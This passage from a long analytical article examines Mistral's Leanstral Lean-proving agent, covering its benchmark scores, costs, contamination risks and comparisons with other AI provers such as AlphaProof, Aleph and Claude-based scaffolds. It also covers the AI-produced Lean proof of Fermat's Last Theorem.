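The comparison with Sonnet is fairer because Leanstral scores higher for less money. Two Leanstral attempts cost $36 and score 26.3, while Sonnet costs $549 and scores 23.7. Another commenter, jasonjmcghee, asked whether Mistral had also given Haiku and Sonnet two attempts. The table lists only one result for each, and a second attempt would presumably have raised their scores, but it would also have doubled their cost. At equal budgets, Leanstral leads Haiku up to at least $184, the price of one Haiku run, which is enough for eight Leanstral attempts and a score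 of 31.0. At $1,650, Opus looks like the best choice in the table, although several Sonnet attempts for the same money might have come closer to Opus than Sonnet's single score suggests.

In the same discussion, patall wondered whether mixing models would work better than repeating one. For example, a user could try Leanstral twice on every task and give only the failures to Opus. If the scores are percentages of tasks and Opus costs the same for each task, this would cost about $1,250 in total and score at least as well as using Opus for everything. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the tasks left for Opus would tend to be the hard ones.

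### When are repeated attempts fair?

When the theorem statement is fixed, Lean identifies any correct proof among the attempts, so pass@k reflects what the user actually gets. The user can also stop at the first success, which saves money on easier tasks. For most other uses of a language model, pass@k overstates how useful the model is, because someone still has to find the right answer among the attempts.

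This reasoning doesn't extend to new definitions. If 16 attempts produce four different versions of ZHat and all of them compile, Lean can't determine which one Buzzard wanted. If a benchmark grades them against the project's own version, or with a judge, its pass@16 score would include successes that a user without the answer couldn't identify. Single-attempt scores don't have this problem, and how much it affects FLTEval's pass@16 score depends on how many tasks involve new definitions and how Mistral graded them.

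### Which rivals, and in which scaffold?

All the closed models in the table come from Anthropic. DarkNova6, another commenter on Hacker News, thought Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have been a more interesting comparison. Mistral also left out specialised provers, but many of these handle single problems and might not have worked on a whole repository.

Mistral ran every model in its own scaffold, Vibe, without modifying it for the test. This is a reasonable way to compare the models themselves. But Mistral trained at least the later version of Leanstral in Vibe, while developers often use Claude models in Claude Code. The Claude models might therefore have scored higher in Claude Code, and FLTEval doesn't measure by how much.

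### The July update

Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9 with one attempt and 43.2 with eight, according to Mistral AI's July announcement. Going from one attempt to eight added 14.3 points, compared with 9.1 for the March version, so the new version solves more tasks on some attempts but not others.

The announcement gives the March version's score for eight attempts as 31.9, but the March table lists 31.9 for 16 attempts and 31.0 for eight. The announcement's figure could be a copying mistake or come from a new run. It makes little difference, and if it is a mistake, Mistral understated its improvement, which would be 12.2 points instead of 11.3.

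Mistral also says that the new version beats Opus 4.6 "at one-seventh the cost". This comparison is much better than March's because Leanstral now scores higher as well as costing less. But Opus still gets only one attempt to Leanstral's eight, and it leads by 10.7 points when both get one. A seventh of Opus's $1,650 is about $236, or $29 per attempt, so each Leanstral attempt seems to cost around 60% more than it did in March. Mistral also used the same Opus model for comparison as in March, although AI models were improving quickly.

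### Could the models have seen the answers?

Any of the models may have trained on the finished code in Buzzard's public repository. Leanstral 1.5 is a particular concern because, according to Jana and colleagues, it trained on 6.5 billion tokens of Lean. Mistral hasn't said whether it removed Buzzard's project from them. The agent could also find an answer during the test if the task's files include later versions of the project.

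The models probably didn't solve most of the tasks from memory, since even Opus missed more than half of the available points. But a few remembered answers could change the order of models that are only a point or two apart, such as Leanstral and Haiku with one attempt each. Mistral could test for this by separately scoring pull requests from before and after each model's training data ends. If a model did much worse on the later ones, it had probably memorised some of the earlier ones. Neither announcement includes such a comparison.

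### A complete proof in eleven days

In early September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in August, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They ran on an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion output tokens.

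The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. Anthropic's longer account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, says that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Other agents usually checked that an intermediate statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The finished proof uses only the three standard axioms and passed both comparator and nanoda.

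Buzzard congratulated Anthropic in a 4 September blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026). In December 2025, he had called big assumed theorems like Mazur's the real bottleneck and written that it "would be great" if an AI could formalise one. On the fifth day, Claude's agents proved the case of Mazur's theorem that they needed.

The announcement doesn't give Anthropic a score on FLTEval, which tests a different task from the one Claude's agents did. The agents could choose their own definitions and intermediate theorems as long as they proved the final theorem. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of the proof with the mathematical papers it draws on. It finds that some intermediate results covered only the special case the proof needed and that others used different definitions from the papers, but it finds no mathematical errors. A contributor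 to Buzzard's project has less freedom, because later work has to build on each new definition.

The proof also doesn't complete Buzzard's project. It follows an older version of the argument than the one he is formalising, and Anthropic acknowledges that the code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), about another large proof by AI agents, cites Anthropic's work to show the difference between verifying a theorem and building code that other people can reuse. In the 2025 thread, Buzzard called an unidiomatic proof ten times longer than necessary "a step backwards", because he would have to maintain it for years. He has since become more positive about AI's output, telling Anthropic that such proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". From Mistral's description, FLTEval doesn't appear to measure whether a proof is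 short or easy to maintain.

The proof does change how to read the scores. Opus 4.6's 39.6 was the highest in March, but it doesn't show what AI could do with this kind of mathematics by August. The proof also makes contamination harder to rule out, because Anthropic published all the code on GitHub, including 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and a related one. A developer who wants to keep FLTEval's answers out of a model's training data now has to filter out these files as well as the original repository.

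New tasks would be a better solution, and Buzzard's project may supply them. Reservoir lists a new version of the project's code dated 19 September, two weeks after Buzzard's post about the complete proof.

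## What other AI theorem provers existed, and what was new about Leanstral?

In its launch post, Mistral AI contrasted Leanstral with two other kinds of prover: "wrappers around large generalist models" and systems that "focus on single math problems". Both kinds existed in March 2026, and some were much stronger at mathematics than Leanstral. These provers differ mainly in how much of a proof the model writes before Lean responds.

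### Writing the whole proof at once

The simplest provers read a theorem statement and write a complete proof. Given `fast_eq_slow`, the earlier theorem about adding the numbers from 1 to `n`, such a model reasons in text and then writes everything that comes after `by`. If one tactic near the end fails, Lean rejects the whole proof and the model starts again. Researchers often allow 32 attempts per theorem.

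The best-known provers of this kind came out in 2025, all with open weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose larger version has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek made training examples by having a general model split hard theorems into smaller steps, which a small prover then proved. Kimina-Prover, from the non-profit Numina and the company Moonshot AI, was trained with reinforcement learning to mix informal reasoning with fragments of Lean before writing the final proof. Goedel-Prover-V2, from a team led by Princeton University, has up to 32 billion parameters. It can read Lean's errors and revise its proof, which is a small step towards an agent.

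These provers can be very small. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one with 4 billion parameters that solved 86.1% of miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, within 32 attempts. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model solved 82.4%. The researchers started with about 800,000 examples that Lean had checked and trained the model on easy problems before hard ones. They then expanded the collection to about 2 million by having a model write variations on the statements. Lean didn't check most of the new proofs, but 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000 were valid.

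The researchers also altered the miniF2F problems, and every prover they tested did worse on the new versions. High scores on the original problems therefore probably come partly from training on similar ones.

Research mathematics is much harder for these models. Jana and colleagues gave provers theorems and proofs in English and asked for complete Lean versions with the same meaning. Goedel-Prover-V2 succeeded on 0.4% of the tasks within four attempts, though the test was harsh for a model that takes a Lean statement as input. Even when another model translated the statement first, none of these provers got above 2.3%.

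### Searching and building up lemmas

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for a proof one tactic at a time, and Lean checks each one. One part of its neural network proposes tactics for the current goal, and another estimates how hard the goal will be to finish. Lean runs a tactic and returns the new goals, and AlphaProof selects which to work on next, building a tree of partial proofs. If a tactic such as `omega` fails in one branch, AlphaProof can go back to an earlier goal and try a different tactic, keeping the steps that led to that goal. When a tactic splits a goal into cases, AlphaProof has to prove every case.

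For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variations and trains on them before returning to the original. This is slow. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached the silver-medal standard, some problems took up to three days. DeepMind has described the method but hasn't released the weights.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover proposes lemmas that might be useful, proves them separately and keeps the finished ones in a pool for later attempts. For `fast_eq_slow`, the key lemma would be `two_mul_slowSum`, which reduces the proof of the main theorem to two lines. Seed-Prover 1.5, from December 2025, is also an agent. ByteDance trained it to call Lean, search Mathlib and run Python code while it builds a proof lemma by lemma. Its weights are closed too.

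Aristotle, from the American company Harmonic, combines a search through Lean proofs with informal reasoning that suggests lemmas. In cod1r's Hacker News thread *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a commenter who works at Harmonic explained that users can also give Aristotle a proof in English, and that it has a good chance of translating the proof into Lean if the proof is correct. Harmonic offers Aristotle to the public as a service but keeps the system closed.

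*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a public collection of problems stated in Lean, credits Seed-Prover and Aristotle with results equivalent to a gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad. It also describes how the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The Lean statement included an extra assumption by mistake, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the proof also worked for the problem Erdős had intended.

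### Agents around general models

A third approach gives Lean tools to a general model that someone else has trained. Numina's *Numina-Lean-Agent*, published in January 2026, runs Anthropic's Claude inside Claude Code with tools for checking proofs and searching libraries. AxProverBase, which Axiomatic AI published in February, is deliberately minimal. The model revises its proof after each error, searches the library and keeps notes so it doesn't lose track. Both projects released their code. Aleph Prover, an agent from Logical Intelligence, is closed. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*, it is the only system ahead of Leanstral 1.5 on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

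*OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open scaffold with a more elaborate division of labour. A planner keeps a short "whiteboard" with the current plan and the approaches that have failed. It gives several workers tasks such as proving a lemma or looking for a counterexample. The workers don't see each other's output, so a bad idea is less likely to spread. A verifier criticises each worker's result without seeing the reasoning behind it. The planner can store Lean code for later use only if Lean accepts it.

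The scaffold can matter as much as a new model. In the test by Jana and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved 41.9% of the tasks in plain Claude Code and 72.5% with Numina's agent, which cost $2.03 per attempt. OpenGauss, another open scaffold, made by Math Inc., solved 54.3% with the same model and cost $1.80 per attempt.

### Was Leanstral the first?

Mistral calls Leanstral "the first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4" in its launch post, but only "our first" in its documentation.

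An agent's model weights and scaffold can each be open or closed. The table shows which were open in each system.

| System | Published | Open weights | Open scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | Yes | Not designed as agents |
| StepFun-Prover | July 2025 | Yes | Simple loop with Lean |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | No | No |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | January 2026 | No, uses Claude | Partly, runs in Claude Code |
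| AxProverBase | February 2026 | Depends on the model | Yes |
| Leanstral | March 2026 | Yes | Yes, Mistral Vibe |

If an open scaffold is enough to make an agent open, Leanstral was not the first open agent, because AxProverBase had come out a month earlier. Numina's agent was older still, but it runs in Claude Code, which is closed. People mostly used both agents with closed models, which meant sending their mathematics to another company.

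If open weights are enough, the closest predecessor is StepFun-Prover, from the Chinese company StepFun. It was trained with reinforcement learning to send Lean code to the checker in the middle of its reasoning, read the response and continue, which fits the usual definition of an agent. But it had only one tool and worked on one theorem at a time, while Leanstral edits files and runs commands throughout a project.

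Leanstral was probably the first release to combine open weights, an open scaffold and training for work in whole Lean repositories. This is an advance, but a narrower one than Mistral suggested.

Some evidence suggests that Leanstral's training for agent work matters. Without tools, Leanstral 1.5 solved 3.0% of Jana and colleagues' tasks, while GPT-OSS-120B, a general open model from OpenAI of about the same size, solved 3.5%. With tools, Leanstral 1.5 solved 12.6%. The researchers didn't run GPT-OSS-120B with the same tools, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from Leanstral's training and how much any model would get from seeing Lean's errors.

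### Lean proofs of major results

Later in 2026, AI systems began producing Lean proofs of results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. *Formal Conjectures* lists three. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial functions. Another solves the Hopf problem by constructing a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. In the third, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

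The collection already contained Lean statements of these problems, so the provers didn't have to write their own. OpenAI made only technical changes to the Navier–Stokes statement, such as to its imports and notation.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results from the same unreleased model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 and calls that day one of the biggest in mathematical history. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. Roughly, this means that no efficient algorithm can do it unless efficient algorithms also exist for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are hard.

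Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, found the paper very hard to read. "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics," she wrote to him that night. She called the central construction completely new and bizarre. Aaronson added that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release yet, so Lean had checked the Unique Games proof before people understood it.

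Not every result had such a check. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more Lean versions as it obtains them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the theoretical computer science and related results, marks which ones have a Lean version and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October and published a Lean version. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many computing problems have no fast solution.

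OpenAI estimates that the average result in the October release took the equivalent of only about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chat service. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). These figures are for finding the results, and producing the Lean versions may have taken much more computing.

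OpenAI also used Lean differently from Mistral, publishing papers in ordinary mathematical language with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Leanstral works in Lean from the start and uses the errors Lean reports to find the proof. If a system can solve a problem informally, Lean is mainly useful for convincing other people that the proof is correct, but a weaker model needs Lean to detect its mistakes.

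### Who leads Lean's leaderboard?

lean-eval, the public leaderboard for AI provers on Lean's website, collects hard theorems that usually already have a published proof in ordinary mathematics. Anyone can submit a Lean proof.

The top two entries on lean-eval are Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, with 264 problems solved, and a team called Humanfia, with 262. Axiom Prover's latest submission was on 15 October 2026. The problems vary greatly in difficulty. Some are textbook results, such as the fact that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into two parts. Others are recent research, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction.

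Humanfia's entry is listed under one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the team says this label is old. The team used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol together for one of its hardest proofs, of a theorem that rules out a certain kind of infinite symmetry in three-dimensional spaces. John Pardon first proved the theorem in 2013.

Humanfia's scaffold repeatedly split the theorem into smaller statements, froze each one so later agents couldn't change it, and had agents prove them in parallel. Comparator, nanoda and Lean's own kernel checked every step. Agents wrote the whole proof, but people built the scaffold and chose which existing Lean code the agents could use. The proof fills 5,271 files, and the full check took 2 hours and 47 minutes on a four-core machine, mostly for compiling.

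The ranking doesn't compare models cleanly, because teams choose which problems to attempt and how much to spend, and scores aren't adjusted for cost. The organiser acknowledges that it is also biased against Aristotle, as he usually dropped a proposed problem if Aristotle could solve it in a single request. Still, the top of the table shows that scaffolds around large general models can now formalise research mathematics, since Humanfia's proof came from such a system.

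### Is there still a role for a small prover?

The main argument against specialised provers is that general models improve quickly. In Jana and colleagues' test, Claude Code solved 14.8% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, slightly fewer than Leanstral 1.5 solved in an adapted version of Vibe, and 41.9% with Claude Opus 5. Claude Code users got that improvement by switching models, while Mistral would have to train and release a new Leanstral to keep up.

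The usual argument for Leanstral is its low price. When Jana and colleagues ran OpenGauss with Leanstral 1.5 on their own graphics processors, each attempt cost $0.32, less than a fifth of the price with Claude Opus 5. This is useful for someone with thousands of routine lemmas to prove, but less so for a single hard theorem, which a cheaper model may fail to prove however many times it is run.

Privacy is another reason to choose a model like Leanstral. Open Source For You's *Mistral Releases Apache 2.0 Open Source Leanstral 1.5* recommends the model to organisations with strict rules about where their data goes, because they can run it themselves. Researchers can also repeat an experiment with exactly the same model years later, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the model behind the October results.

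But these arguments apply to any open-weight model, including a general one. Kripner and Straka tested the March version of Leanstral and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open general model, on 185 university-level theorems, both with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem. When each model worked in one long conversation with Lean, Kimi solved 36.8% and Leanstral 21.1%. In the OpenProver scaffold, Kimi solved 57.3% and Leanstral 28.1%.

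Mistral built Leanstral for work in repositories rather than for this kind of test, and it scored slightly above Kimi on Mistral's own repository benchmark. OpenProver's planning roles may suit a general model better. Giving both models the same number of tokens also favours Kimi, which has about a trillion parameters and does roughly five times as much arithmetic per token. Still, an organisation that can afford the hardware for Kimi can keep its code private and get a stronger prover for this kind of mathematics. Leanstral's advantage is that it needs a much smaller server.

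A general agent can also delegate to a specialist model. Jana and colleagues had Claude Code plan each proof and pass the Lean work to AIProver, their retrained version of Leanstral 1.5. This setup solved 79.8% of the tasks at $1.55 per attempt, compared with 72.5% at $2.03 for Numina's agent with the same Claude model. With OpenAI's Codex as the planner, AIProver reached 62.4% at $0.85, and Numina's agent reached 44.5% at $1.08. Using the specialist reduces the cost because the expensive general model writes fewer tokens.

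This is the best evidence that a small prover is still useful alongside the strongest general models. However, it comes from the developers of AIProver, who also built the benchmark, and two AI judges decided whether each translation kept its meaning. The gain over Numina's agent also depended on which coding agent the prover was paired with. It was 17.9 points with Codex but only 7.3 with Claude Code, which was already better at Lean. If general models keep getting better at writing Lean, a specialized prover will improve the success rate less, and the main reason to use one will be its lower cost.

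## How strong is Leanstral 1.5 at mathematics?

Besides FLTEval, Mistral tested Leanstral 1.5 on four sets of separate theorems, which are more like exam questions than work in a repository. The model gets a theorem statement in Lean and has to prove it. It did very well on three of the four sets. In other researchers' tests, which used different problems, it solved a little over a third of them, and on one of those tests general models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved far more.

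### From school competitions to doctoral algebra

miniF2F ranges from ordinary school exercises to the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of its problems comes from the first Olympiad, in 1959, and asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) can never be simplified:

```lean
theorem imo_1959_p1 (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < n) :
    Nat.gcd (21 * n + 4) (14 * n + 3) = 1 := by
  sorry
```

`Nat.gcd` is the greatest common divisor. Three times the second number minus twice the first is always 1, so any number that divides both must also divide 1. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 solved every problem in miniF2F's validation and test sets.

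PutnamBench is harder. Its problems come from the Putnam Competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, where the median score is generally two or less out of 120, according to Logical Intelligence, the company behind Aleph Prover. Researchers translated 672 of the problems into Lean by hand, according to the *PutnamBench* project page. Problem B2 from 2006 is to show that in any set of n real numbers, some of them add up to within 1/(n + 1) of a whole number. For 0.4 and 0.7, the limit is 1/3, and their sum, 1.1, is within 0.1 of 1. The usual proof places 0 and the running totals around a circle of circumference 1. Two of these n + 1 points must be at most 1/(n + 1) apart, and the numbers added to get from one total to the other are the ones required.

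Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, or 87.4%. Some of these problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. According to an older guide, PutnamBench offers them in two forms, one that includes the answer in the statement and one that leaves the prover to find it. The second form is harder, and Mistral's announcement doesn't specify which one it used.

FATE-H and FATE-X each contain 100 problems in abstract algebra, with FATE-H at graduate level and FATE-X at doctoral level. A typical exercise in this field, though not from either set, is to prove that every group with 15 elements is cyclic, meaning that some element produces all the others when repeatedly combined with itself. Leanstral solved 87 problems in FATE-H and 34 in FATE-X. Mistral calls both results state of the art.

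Provers had improved quickly on PutnamBench before Leanstral 1.5. When Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *PutnamBench* (2024), provers could solve only a handful of its problems. By about December 2025, coding agents had together solved 220 in experiments described in G-Research's *The Three Horsemen*. Among the open models Leang and colleagues list that write a whole proof at once, their own did best, solving 93 problems with up to 2,048 attempts at each. Leanstral solved over six times as many with eight attempts, but each was a long session with feedback from Lean.

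### Eight attempts of up to 4 million tokens

Mistral also measured how Leanstral's PutnamBench score changes with the token limit for each attempt. Leanstral had eight attempts per problem at every limit. The last column below shows the average number of extra problems solved per doubling of the limit since the previous row.

| Limit per attempt | Most tokens per problem | Solved | Share | Gain per doubling |
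|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 400,000 | 44 | 6.5% | |
| 200,000 | 1.6 million | 244 | 36.3% | 100 |
| 1 million | 8 million | 493 | 73.4% | 107 |
| 4 million | 32 million | 587 | 87.4% | 47 |

At the highest setting, Leanstral could use up to 32 million tokens (8 × 4 million) on each problem, or about 21.5 billion on the whole benchmark. The actual total must be lower because an attempt can end as soon as Lean accepts a proof.

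With a limit of 50,000 tokens, Leanstral has little room to repeatedly try a proof, read the errors and revise. At the compaction threshold Mistral AI suggests for local use, it would compact its context more than 20 times in a 4-million-token attempt. The gains above 1 million tokens therefore show that Leanstral can still make progress after losing the full text of its earlier work many times.

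Mistral emphasises that the score climbs "smoothly and monotonically". This is to be expected, since a longer limit gives the model every chance that a shorter one does. The size of the gains is more impressive, although they slowed by the end, with each doubling after 1 million tokens adding less than half as many problems as before. Mistral also calls this the strongest scaling it has seen from a formal-reasoning model, but the announcement includes no comparable series of results for another model.

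All these scores allow eight attempts per problem (pass@8). Mistral doesn't give a single-attempt score for PutnamBench, so its result there can't be compared directly with results from tests that allow only one attempt.

### What does a solved problem cost?

Mistral says Leanstral costs about $4 per problem and compares it with two provers that are similar or stronger. The table also includes Aleph's later result.

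| Prover | Solved | Cost per problem | Where the cost comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | About $4 | Mistral, method not stated |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, high setting | 580 | $300 or more | Mistral's estimate |
| Aleph Prover, December 2025 | 637 | About $54 | Its developer |
| Aleph Prover, January 2026 | 668 | About $68 | Its developer |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 672 | About $74 | Its developer |

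Mistral must have based the $4 on an assumed price for tokens or computing time, because the Leanstral endpoint was free. If every problem had used the full 32 million tokens, $4 would mean 12.5 cents per million tokens. If the average was 8 million, it would mean 50 cents. Mistral doesn't say which price it used or whether the $4 covers all eight attempts.

The $300 figure for Seed-Prover is an estimate based on its budget of 10 days on an NVIDIA H20 processor for each problem, which implies a price of $1.25 an hour. Because the budget is a maximum, Seed-Prover's average cost was lower if it solved many problems early. In that case, Leanstral's cost advantage is smaller than the 75-fold difference between these figures.

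The two prices for Aleph match averages that Logical Intelligence had already published in *Aleph prover* (2025) and its update, *Aleph prover* (2026). Each version described the problems solved since the previous one, so the averages may not cover the whole benchmark.

The August figure is clearer. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the 672 proofs cost $49,713.80 in total, including nearly all the failed attempts. The cheapest proof cost 9 cents and the most expensive $1,468.74. A few very hard problems therefore raise Aleph's average, and Leanstral may have failed on many of them. A better comparison would use only the problems both provers solved.

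Leanstral's lead over Seed-Prover is less certain than its lower cost, and the two are effectively tied on PutnamBench. Mistral credits Leanstral with solving seven more problems, but the benchmark has grown. When Seed-Prover 1.5 came out in December 2025, Logical Intelligence gave the previous best leaderboard result as 462 out of 660. If Seed-Prover's 580 was also out of 660, it solved 87.9% of the problems, slightly more than Leanstral's 87.4%.

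### The provers Mistral set aside

Mistral acknowledges that some provers ranked above Leanstral on PutnamBench in July, but says they worked under different conditions. Some had a proof in ordinary language to guide them, while others, such as Aleph, cost far more. Aleph was therefore not the only system ahead of Leanstral, contrary to what The Decoder had reported.

The first reason is a good one, because a prover that already has an argument in English needs to translate it, while Leanstral has to find one. Mistral therefore compared Leanstral with the version of Goedel-Architect, another prover, that doesn't get such guidance. A higher price matters to anyone choosing a prover, but it isn't a reason to leave one out of a ranking by problems solved. Aleph solved 81 more problems in January than Leanstral did in July.

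While working on PutnamBench, Aleph found 28 Lean statements that didn't match the English problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections. If Mistral tested Leanstral on the uncorrected statements, some may have been impossible to prove, so its score may slightly understate its ability. Other errors could have made problems easier.

### A test that includes research mathematics

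The most useful outside evaluation is in *Formal Conjectures*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. Leanstral 1.5 proved 38 of a fixed set of 100 statements.

Of the 100 statements in FC100SolvedSet1, 50 are solved research problems. The rest are 34 tests of definitions, nine basic facts about new definitions and seven textbook problems. The wider collection often pairs an open conjecture with cases that mathematicians have settled. For instance, nobody knows whether a Hadamard matrix exists in every size divisible by 4. Such a matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The paper mentions the known cases, up to size 664, as the kind of solved result the collection can include.

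The researchers ran Leanstral once in Mistral Vibe, with its reasoning set to high. It could use tools, including the command line, but had no internet access, and the researchers hid any existing proofs of the problems. They gave some of the other models tools as well:

| System | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | Not tested | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.8% | Not tested |
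| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.6% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |

Leanstral, which used tools, scored higher than every GPT and Gemini model that worked without them. Those models had to write a proof in one go with no feedback from Lean, so the fair comparison is with GPT-5.6 Luna using tools, which beat Leanstral by 24 percentage points. In another test, described below, Luna is the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Claude Opus 5 did about as well without tools as Leanstral did with them.

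Gemini 3.1 Pro has no ordinary result with tools, but it was the main model in a development version of AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that combines Gemini with feedback from Lean and the AlphaProof search system. Nexus solved 66% of the problems, costing up to $100 per problem. AlphaProof alone solved 43.1% to 48.7%, depending on how long it searched.

Leanstral's 38% comes from a single run on 100 problems, so a second run might differ by a few points. The systems that the researchers ran ten times had standard deviations of only 0.9 to 2.1 points, so a gap of 24 points is too large to attribute to luck. Errors in the problem statements don't explain the gap either, because every system faced the same statements. A later audit found 14 that didn't match their sources, but only four of those were impossible to prove.

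The setup may have put Leanstral at some disadvantage. The paper's appendix mentions lean-lsp-mcp for the Claude models but not for Leanstral, even though Mistral trained Leanstral to use it. The paper doesn't give a token limit for Leanstral, and its authors warn that it is hard to set up every outside prover optimally. They had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI's models over Mistral's, though, since both companies compete with Google.

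Leanstral's 38 successes may include few research problems, or even none, because half of the set consists of supporting statements and the paper doesn't break the score down by type. The same is true of the GPT and Gemini models without tools, but Claude Opus 5 with tools must have solved at least 18 research problems to reach 68.

### A test with several candidate answers

For a second outside test, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, took school competition problems and replaced the answer in each Lean statement with a blank. A prover received eight possible answers for each problem, including the correct one. It had to name up to two values and write a single proof that would work for them. It could also suggest a value of its own.

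With five outputs per statement, Leanstral 1.5 found an answer and proof that Lean accepted for 34.0% of the statements. Gobble-Prover, a model the researchers trained for this task, reached 35.7% with 1.7 billion parameters, about a seventieth of Leanstral's total. The model they started from reached 8.1%.

| Problems | Leanstral 1.5 | Gobble-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.9% | 31.0% |
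| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.7% | 13.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 3.7% | 7.5% |

These problems are at roughly the level of miniF2F, where Leanstral scored 100%, but here it had to answer in a single response. It couldn't run Lean, read the errors and try again, which is most of what makes it effective. It also sometimes changed the statement it was supposed to prove, and the researchers didn't send those outputs to Lean. Their totals imply about 18,000 outputs from Leanstral but only 6,800 calls to Lean, so well over half of the outputs were never checked. The score therefore depends heavily on how well Leanstral followed an unfamiliar format, which Gobble-Prover had been trained on.

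Another obstacle was that smaller AI models had translated the statements, and some translations were wrong. In one problem, children share 12 sweets and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The Lean version required only a number that divides 12, so 6 was also an acceptable answer. The researchers used such double answers to detect bad translations. Other errors can make a statement unprovable, so 34.0% isn't simply the share of competition problems Leanstral can solve.

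### Saturated benchmarks and leaked solutions

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. miniF2F was already saturated before Leanstral 1.5, and *Formal Conjectures* describes scores above 99% on it as routine. Leanstral's score of 100% shows that it has no serious weakness in school competition mathematics, but not how it compares with other leading systems. PutnamBench could still distinguish between provers in July, but Aleph completed it in August. Of the four benchmarks, only FATE-X left Leanstral much room to improve.

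Leaked solutions are harder to assess. *Formal Conjectures* lists miniF2F, PutnamBench and FATE among the benchmarks where published answers make it hard to tell reasoning from memory. The maintainers of PutnamBench asked people not to post Lean proofs publicly, but students and teachers have long published solutions to Putnam problems in English. A model that remembers such a solution still has the difficult task of turning it into Lean, but it doesn't have to come up with the idea. Mistral's announcement doesn't report a check for leaked solutions or mention whether Leanstral could search the internet during the tests.

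Leaks affect the outside tests too. Many of the supporting statements in the *Formal Conjectures* set already had public Lean proofs, and hiding those proofs during the test doesn't remove them from a model's training data. The researchers have since released a second set containing only solved research problems with no known Lean proof, which would be a better test of Leanstral.

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by keeping its 100 test problems private. They come from advanced undergraduate and graduate textbooks and qualifying exams. One example on its page is to find a continuous, bounded function that tends to 0 so slowly that no positive power of its absolute value has a finite integral. The model chose 1/log(x + 2) and proved that it works. By 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Aleph had each solved every problem, so this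 benchmark is saturated too.

Vals AI doesn't list Leanstral. Two of Mistral's general models, Mistral Large 4 Preview and Mistral Medium 3.5, solved only 10% and 9% of the problems. Leanstral's specialised training probably makes it much better at Lean than these models, but it has no score on the same problems to confirm this.

### Why are the outside scores so much lower?

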